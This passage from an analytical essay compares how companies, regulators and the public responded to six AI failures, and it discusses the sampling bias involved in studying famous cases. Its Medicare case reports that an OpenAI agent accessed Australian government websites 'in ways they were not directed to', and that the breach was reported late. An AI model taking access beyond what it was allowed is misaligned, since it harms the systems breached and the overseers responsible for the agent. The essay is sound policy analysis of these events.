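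OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry, which Altman did not attend. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Kwon said that OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that this should not have happened. His wording attributes the behaviour to the models, although the company apologised for it.

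The planned regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that break safety rules or fail to report incidents quickly. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. No charges against OpenAI had been announced by 11 November. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

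It is hard to tell how much of this came from public anger. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) described "widespread shock", but that doesn't show whom people blamed. Albanese had also been arguing for AI standards since at least July, and a parliamentary committee on AI already existed. The breach gave the government a vivid example to support a policy it already wanted.

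### Wrong answers about voting

NPR reported in November 2026 that chatbots had also given some wrong or outdated answers about voting before the US midterms on 3 November. Such errors could matter a great deal in total, but they are unlikely to make many people angry at a company or give them reason to complain. Someone who reads a wrong registration deadline may assume that they left it too late, and someone who learns of the problem at the polling station may blame the election office. Even a voter who blamed the chatbot would struggle to put a monetary value on a lost vote.

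### What the cases have in common

The table separates the time before the public knew about a failure from the time after. The Cruise dates refer to the dragging, which the company had left out of its first account. The table omits the voting answers because they were many separate errors by different chatbots, with no single date or defendant.

| Case | Who was harmed | Who got most of the blame | Before the public knew | First major response after that | Main pressure |
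|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | Students across England | Government | No delay | Reversal, 4 days | Protest |
| Cruise | One pedestrian | Cruise | 22 days | Permits suspended, same day | Regulator |
| AI Overviews | Nobody identified | Google | Days | Corrections within 16 days of launch | Mockery |
| Teenage suicides | Setzer, Raine and their families | Mostly the companies | About 8 and 4½ months | Safety changes announced, same day | Lawsuits |
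| Medicare portal | A government agency | OpenAI, and "the agent" | 98 days | Apology, 5 days; plan for a regulator, 47 days | Government |

Organisations usually responded within days or weeks of the public finding out, but in the Medicare case and the two suicides, the public took far longer than that to find out. This suggests that late discovery protected companies at least as much as leniency did. But a quick response can also be a small one. A company can announce a new safety message in less than a day, while the settlement with Garcia came almost two years after Setzer's death.

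An identifiable victim helped bring about a stronger response in several of the cases. Students could appear on television with their predicted and actual grades, and Garcia could testify about her son. Google's mocked summaries had no such victim, and the company needed to make only modest corrections. But the Medicare breach had no injured patient either, and it led to the most ambitious regulatory plan of the six. In that case, politicians reacted to what an agent might do next time. Albanese called the direct implications minor but said there could be more serious ones elsewhere.

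More severe failures did not always draw a faster response. The two deaths were the gravest harms, and the public learned of them slowly. The exam grades injured nobody physically, but they affected thousands of people on the same morning, and all of them knew whom to hold responsible. The shared timing and the knowledge of who was responsible may have mattered more for protest than the size of each person's loss.

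Cruise and OpenAI both made their position worse by how they disclosed their failures. The DMV listed misrepresentation among its reasons for suspending Cruise's permits, and late reporting was the Australian government's most consistent complaint about OpenAI. OpenAI did report the breach itself, after reviewing its own records, so "concealment" is too strong a word for its delay. The table cannot include failures that companies hid successfully, so it can't show whether hiding a failure usually leaves a company worse off.

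The DMV could act quickly because it issued the permits. No comparable body could order Google to withdraw its summaries in May 2024, and Australia is only now proposing to create an AI regulator. A clear defendant seems to help where no regulator has such power. Garcia and the Raines each knew which company's chatbot their child had used, but a misinformed voter may have asked two chatbots and checked an election website, and not remember which was wrong.

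### Why six famous cases can mislead

Famous cases, like the incident databases, leave out the errors that everyone excused or nobody noticed. The six cases therefore show what can happen when people object to an AI error, but not how often they object. A company or a government had to respond in each of the five cases in the table, but that doesn't mean people seldom tolerate AI errors.

Choosing famous cases can also make unrelated features look connected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 errors occur. Half have an identifiable victim, half involve a cover-up that later comes out, and the two are unrelated, so 25 errors have both features and 25 have neither. If an error becomes famous when it has at least one of them, 75 do. Half of the 50 famous errors with a victim involve a cover-up, compared with all 25 of the famous errors without a victim. A researcher who looked only at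 famous errors would wrongly conclude that companies hide failures more often when there is no identifiable victim.

Six cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. The Cruise case had an identifiable victim, a severe injury, an incomplete account, a powerful regulator and a clear defendant, so comparing it with the other five cannot show which factor led Cruise to lose its permits. The cases also differ in other ways, such as country, year and whether the organisation had to face voters.

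The details within each case are better evidence than comparisons between cases. The DMV gave its reasons in its order, and England's reversal came only four days after the results, which left little time for anything except protest and political alarm to have an effect. Even so, officials may not state all their reasons, and we can't test whether England would have reversed course in August 2020 if students had reacted more calmly.

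A better study would select errors before anyone knew how the public would react to them. Researchers could ask several chatbots the same questions and record every wrong answer, whether or not a user had complained. They could then check a year later which answers each company had corrected, to see how much companies fix when almost nobody is angry about the errors.
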